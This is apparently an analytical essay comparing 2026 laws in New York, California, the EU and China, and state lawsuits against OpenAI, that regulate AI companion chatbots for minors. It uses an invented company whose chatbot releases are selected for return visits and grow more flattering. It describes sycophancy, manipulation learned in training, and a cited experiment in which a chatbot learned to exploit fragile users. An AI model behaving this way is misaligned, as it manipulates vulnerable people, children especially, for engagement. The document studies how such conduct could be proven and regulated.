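The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) makes it unlawful to provide "unsafe AI companion features" to anyone under 18. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to most general chatbots, because it covers any generative system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language. The exceptions are systems for a business's internal use, and bots for customer service, research or technical help that can't respond on other topics. Operators have to check users' ages, so they can't avoid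 the law by not asking.

The Act calls all twelve items design features, but it defines most of them by what the chatbot tells a child. It forbids outputs suggesting that the chatbot is human, feels emotions, has a relationship with the child, or holds personal opinions. It also forbids unprompted questions about feelings, encouragement of secrecy or isolation, promotion of self-harm or drug use, and sexual material. One item restricts memory by forbidding the chatbot to use health or other personal information that the child disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Another lets the attorney general add to the list other features that simulate companionship.

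The flattery clause applies directly to the invented company. To enforce it, the attorney general would need only transcripts of conversations with users under 18 and an accepted test for flattery. The company's stated goal and its way of choosing releases would be irrelevant, so renaming either would not help it. But the clause doesn't stop the company from choosing versions by how often users return, so another behaviour that brings people back could replace the flattery.

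The clause also has no threshold. A feature is unsafe if it produces flattery "at any point during" an interaction. If the company cut flattery to one reply in a thousand, and children received a million replies a day, a thousand of those replies would still be flattering. The Act allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but doesn't specify whether a violation is a reply, a child or a feature. If each flattering reply were a violation, the maximum penalty would be $25 million a day.

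Clause (k), on engagement, comes closest to describing the company's conduct. To use it, the attorney general would have to identify a guardrail, show outputs that broke it, and connect them to the pursuit of engagement. The guardrail would come from the company's documents and the outputs from transcripts. The connection is harder to show, because a single reply doesn't reveal why training or a launch review favoured it. The best evidence would be the launch records and a test of the released and rejected versions on the same conversations. If the versions with more return visits broke the guardrail more often, the attorney general would have a case.

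The company's best defence would be that it had no guardrail against flattery, so there was nothing to supersede. This is a fault in the drafting, because a developer that writes detailed safety rules gives the state more to enforce than one that writes none. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on unsafe chatbot features for minors* (2026), a summary by an advocacy group that supported the bill, describes the ban as covering features that put validation or engagement over "user safety or guardrails". That wording would cover a company without guardrails, but the clause itself mentions only guardrails.

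Business groups quickly attacked the law as unconstitutionally vague and overly broad, Atkins (2026) reports in *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids*. Under the US Constitution, a law can be void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* addressed an earlier version with nearly the same engagement clause. It called that clause "vague and circular" because the clause doesn't separate optimising engagement from giving a helpful, responsive answer. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, made a milder criticism in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, saying that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, which leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational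 responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

The objection is strong against the engagement clause, because the same sentence can both answer a question helpfully and bring people back. It is weaker against the flattery clause, because researchers have measured both flattery and sycophancy. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* notes that the Act defines neither term, but the attorney general may issue rules that adopt a definition and a permitted level. Rules could also help with the engagement clause if they directed investigators to how a company chooses versions, since that process leaves records they can examine.

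The trade association CCIA (2026) wanted the bill limited to children under 13, arguing that a 16-year-old doing research needs wider access than a 7-year-old. It also complained that the bill ignored New York's existing law on companion chatbots, which has required operators since November 2025 to tell users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The new Act leaves that law in place, so companion chatbots will have to follow both.

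### What California took out and what it put back

In July 2025, California's SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The technology trade groups TechNet and CCIA opposed the bill. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed that October, published as LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), does not contain this requirement. A CalMatters digest shows that a duty to tell people the chatbot is artificial replaced it. A later analysis by the California Legislature records that amendments also replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and that the bill lost some of its support.

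Under SB 243, the invented company has to give that notice where a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, keep a protocol for conversations about suicide and, from July 2027, report each year how often it referred users to crisis services. It can do all this and still release whichever version brings more people back. Even the deleted clause might not have stopped it. Staff have kept choosing versions that people return to unprompted, so the company could argue that its chatbot never encourages anyone to return.

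The two states also define artificial intelligence differently. New York's definition refers to a system that works toward "human-defined objectives", while California's SB 243 covers "explicit or implicit objectives". Only California's wording clearly includes an objective that a model has learned and nobody wrote down. This difference should rarely affect which chatbots are covered, because developers always give a chatbot some objective, but California's wording makes it harder to argue that a learned tendency falls outside the law.

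In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI, which publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The law replaces SB 243's duties toward known minors, and most of its requirements take effect on 1 July 2027. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), combines three of the four kinds of rule.

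The design-feature rules set defaults that only a parent can change. These defaults turn off push notifications and, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. They also limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. An inspector could check these settings in minutes, but they do little to keep a child from returning every day, since a child who visits for ten minutes every evening stays far below both limits.

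The output rules require "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return frequently, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, or using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". The invented company's growing flattery is therefore a problem in California too. Unlike New York's wording, California's lets the company defend itself by showing that it tested for flattery and kept it low.

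The effect rule is the risk assessment. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must evaluate each "covered harm" to children, explain its methods, and reduce the risks it finds. It must justify relying only on public benchmarks. Severe psychological or emotional harm counts if it is reasonably foreseeable, so the operator's belief that its product improves wellbeing would be no excuse.

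Two parts of the wording could still let the company avoid the statute. The first is the definition of a substantial modification as one that "materially changes" what the chatbot does or how well it does it. The statute sets no fixed reference version, so small rises in dependence could add up over the company's 26 releases a year without any single rise looking material. The second is the "reasonable child", because an operator could argue that a harm confined to unusually fragile children doesn't count. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to exploit a fragile minority of users while treating everyone else well. New York's definition of deception, by contrast, expressly includes "credulous and unthinking minors".

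SB 1119 also bans dark patterns, which it defines by their "substantial effect" on a user's autonomy, regardless of intent. The ban applies only to the interface for the required safety features and controls, so it is much narrower than the definition alone suggests. It could cover a hidden parental setting, but not a conversation that makes a child dependent.

### What California's auditors must examine

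Each operator with child users must have an independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before it first releases a chatbot if that is later, and then every two years. It must also have an audit before making any substantial modification that its own assessment shows to be riskier for children. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, and the invented company would probably be one of them.

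The auditor reports whether the operator "has established and adhered to policies and practices" to comply with the law. The report must describe those policies, the measures adopted against covered harms, the testing of whether these measures work, the internal controls and any material departures from the law. These requirements do not oblige the auditor to measure how dependent children have become, test what the model has learned to pursue, or find out how the company chooses between versions. An operator with well-kept documents could pass the audit even if its own tests were weak.

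A determined auditor can go somewhat further, because the law gives access to all documentation reasonably necessary for the audit and requires the operator to document how it tested its safety measures. If the operator claims that a filter reduces flattery, the auditor can ask for the test results and check whether they cover versions chosen because they increased return visits.

SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on another bill, AB 1405. Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry for AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, in September 2026 (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). If AB 1405 takes effect by 1 January 2027, the shorter version applies. Unlike the longer one, it doesn't require the report to explain the audit's methodology or the lead auditor to certify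 the results under penalty of perjury. The public gets only a high-level summary, and the attorney general can obtain the full report "for cause". Outsiders may therefore learn that an audit took place without learning what it could have detected.

### "The objective, or the effect" in Europe

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. It protects adults as well as children. The ban applies only if the distortion comes from appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

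The words "or the effect" matter for the invented company because its documents contain no plan to distort anyone's behaviour. Recital 29 of the Act adds that the provider need not have intended the harm. Although the Act uses the phrase "purposefully manipulative", the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 read the ban as covering a system that learns manipulative techniques in training, even if nobody intended it to. They mention training on human feedback as one way this can happen.

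A regulator would still have a lot to prove. Flattery alone is probably not enough. If the chatbot also talked lonely users out of seeing friends, the regulator could use transcripts to show a manipulative technique, and a comparison with users of an earlier version to show that people would have decided differently. It would also need evidence of significant harm, such as clinical questionnaires. The case of the 15-year-olds would be easier to bring under a related ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, which has the same "objective, or the effect" wording but doesn't require a manipulative technique.

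The EU's Digital Services Act regulates feeds more than chatbots. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Suppose the invented company also runs a feed of that size and chooses its versions in the same way. Article 27 would require the company to state the main parameters of its recommender system in its terms and conditions, and Article 38 would require it to offer an option not based on profiling. The company could list "wellbeing score" as a main parameter, but users would learn little from that unless it also explained how it calculates the score. The disclosure duty also applies more naturally to the ranking formula than to decisions about which version to launch.

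Articles 34 and 35 go further by requiring the company to assess how the design of its recommender contributes to risks, including serious consequences for physical and mental wellbeing, and to take reasonable and effective measures against them. Under Article 37, independent auditors check at least once a year whether the company has met these duties. This is broader than checking whether the company followed its own policies, because auditors can also find that the policies themselves are inadequate.

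In February 2026 the Commission applied these duties to addictive design, announcing a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations breached the Act. In the Commission's view, TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm these features could do, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how often people open the app and how long minors use it at night. TikTok rejected the finding. The Commission treated frequent opening of an app as a warning sign that the platform had to investigate, whereas the invented company treats this as success.

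### China's rules on emotional interaction

China's interim measures on human-like AI services have been in force since 15 July 2026. Article 2 applies them to services for the public in China that imitate human personality, thinking and ways of communicating in continuing emotional interaction (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026, a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa). The invented chatbot is plainly such a service. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes the measures as the first to make inducement through human-like behaviour the central risk.

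Providers must carry out safety assessments, take measures against addiction, and give extra protection to minors and elderly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (2026) classes Article 10 as a design requirement. The duties against addiction give a Chinese regulator a reason to examine the invented company's usage logs and safety assessment. But a provider can add safeguards against addiction and still choose releases by daily return, so the regulator would also need the launch records to see whether the two conflict.

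### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Each state sued in its own court, as *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) explains, though some news reports described one joint suit. None of the allegations has been established in court.

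The states make claims about how OpenAI built ChatGPT and how it described it. Arizona alleges that the company "engineered ChatGPT to maximize compulsive use among minors", according to a press release by the state's attorney general, Kris Mayes, quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States Accusing ChatGPT of 'Coaching' Children* (2026). It also alleges that ChatGPT's trained tendency to agree overwhelms its safety guardrails. The states allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks. Several complaints concern children under 13, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

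The states rely mainly on consumer protection law and also claim that OpenAI has created a public nuisance. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the states want changes to how ChatGPT deals with young users, civil penalties, damages and the profits made from young users who were harmed. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values.

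OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that no system is perfect, that the company had introduced protections for different ages, and that it would keep improving safeguards such as parental controls and break reminders. OpenAI also offered to work with states on "realistic" policies for the whole industry, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). The response addresses the complaint about missing safeguards more than the complaint about what OpenAI optimised for.

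Arizona may find it hard to prove that OpenAI's purpose was to "maximize compulsive use". Reporters have described an internal target of a 5 per cent rise in daily active users, which is not the same as a rise in compulsive use. To link the two, the state could look for documents showing that staff released a version despite recognising that some of the extra use it produced was compulsive. Without such documents, it would have to show that versions chosen because they increased return visits also increased compulsive use among minors, and that OpenAI had reason to know this.

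A claim that a company misdescribed its product uses the description itself as evidence. A state doesn't have to prove what ChatGPT was optimised for if it can show that a statement about safety was misleading. A single launch review could disprove a promise never to select for return visits, but "Our goal is your wellbeing" would be much harder to disprove. Companies that want to avoid such suits therefore have a reason to keep their public commitments vague.

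### Proof from documents and proof from people

The best argument for purpose rules is that people can know in advance whether they are breaking them. The managers who approve a target know what it is, while its effect on users may take years to appear. A purpose rule can also stop a practice before anyone is hurt, and investigators can prove a breach from emails, targets and launch reviews without studying users. In a 2023 lawsuit, California and other states alleged that Meta had deliberately designed features to addict children. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and strengthen its child safety measures, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*. Because the case was settled, it doesn't show whether a court would have found the evidence of purpose sufficient.

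Purpose rules work best when they name a decision instead of a motive. One document would be enough to prove that the invented company broke a law against "choosing versions of a chatbot for minors by how often they return". A law against "prioritising engagement over wellbeing" would lead to a dispute over what the company believed, and it may sincerely believe that people return because the product helps them.

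Design-feature rules are even easier to follow and enforce. AB 1709, part of the same September package as SB 1119, bars certain platforms from offering users under 16 autoplay and feeds of recommended content. "This is about the features themselves," Newsom said. Meta objected that personalisation is also how it gives teenagers age-appropriate posts. That complaint is fair, because the rule removes good and bad uses of a feature together. The package also includes an effect rule, AB 2, which exposes social media companies to penalties of up to $1 million for each child they negligently harm, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). A platform can comply with every ban on features and still be liable under AB 2 if it causes the same harm in another way.

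The main advantages of effect rules are that they still apply when an objective is renamed, cover harms that nobody intended, and don't need updating whenever designers invent a new feature. But someone has to measure the harm, show that the product caused it, and decide how much is too much.

Causation is especially hard in suits by individuals. Suppose 2 per cent of comparable teenagers become severely dependent on the earlier version of the chatbot, and 4 per cent on the current one. Among 10,000 users that means 400 cases, of which the changes caused about 200, and nobody can tell which. If the changes only added cases, the probability that they caused any particular one is

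(4 − 2) / 4 = 50 per cent

Claimants in a civil case usually have to show that their version of events is more likely than not, so on these figures alone each of the 400 could fail. SB 1119 lets a child sue only for "actual harm as a result of a violation", and emotional harm has to amount to serious distress. A public prosecutor is in a better position because the law sets penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one, without requiring proof of harm to each child. The higher penalty for intentional violations also gives the prosecutor a reason to look for documents about purpose after establishing the violation by other means.

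Neither New York nor California requires companies to keep a comparison group, which would provide the best evidence of an effect. The invented company creates one anyway in the launch test it runs every two weeks. If it assigns users to the two versions at random, a regulator with the records could check whether the version that brought more people back also produced more flattery, longer late-night sessions or more dependent users. The records would also prove what staff selected for. The regulator should ask for them early, since a company has little reason to keep data on rejected versions.
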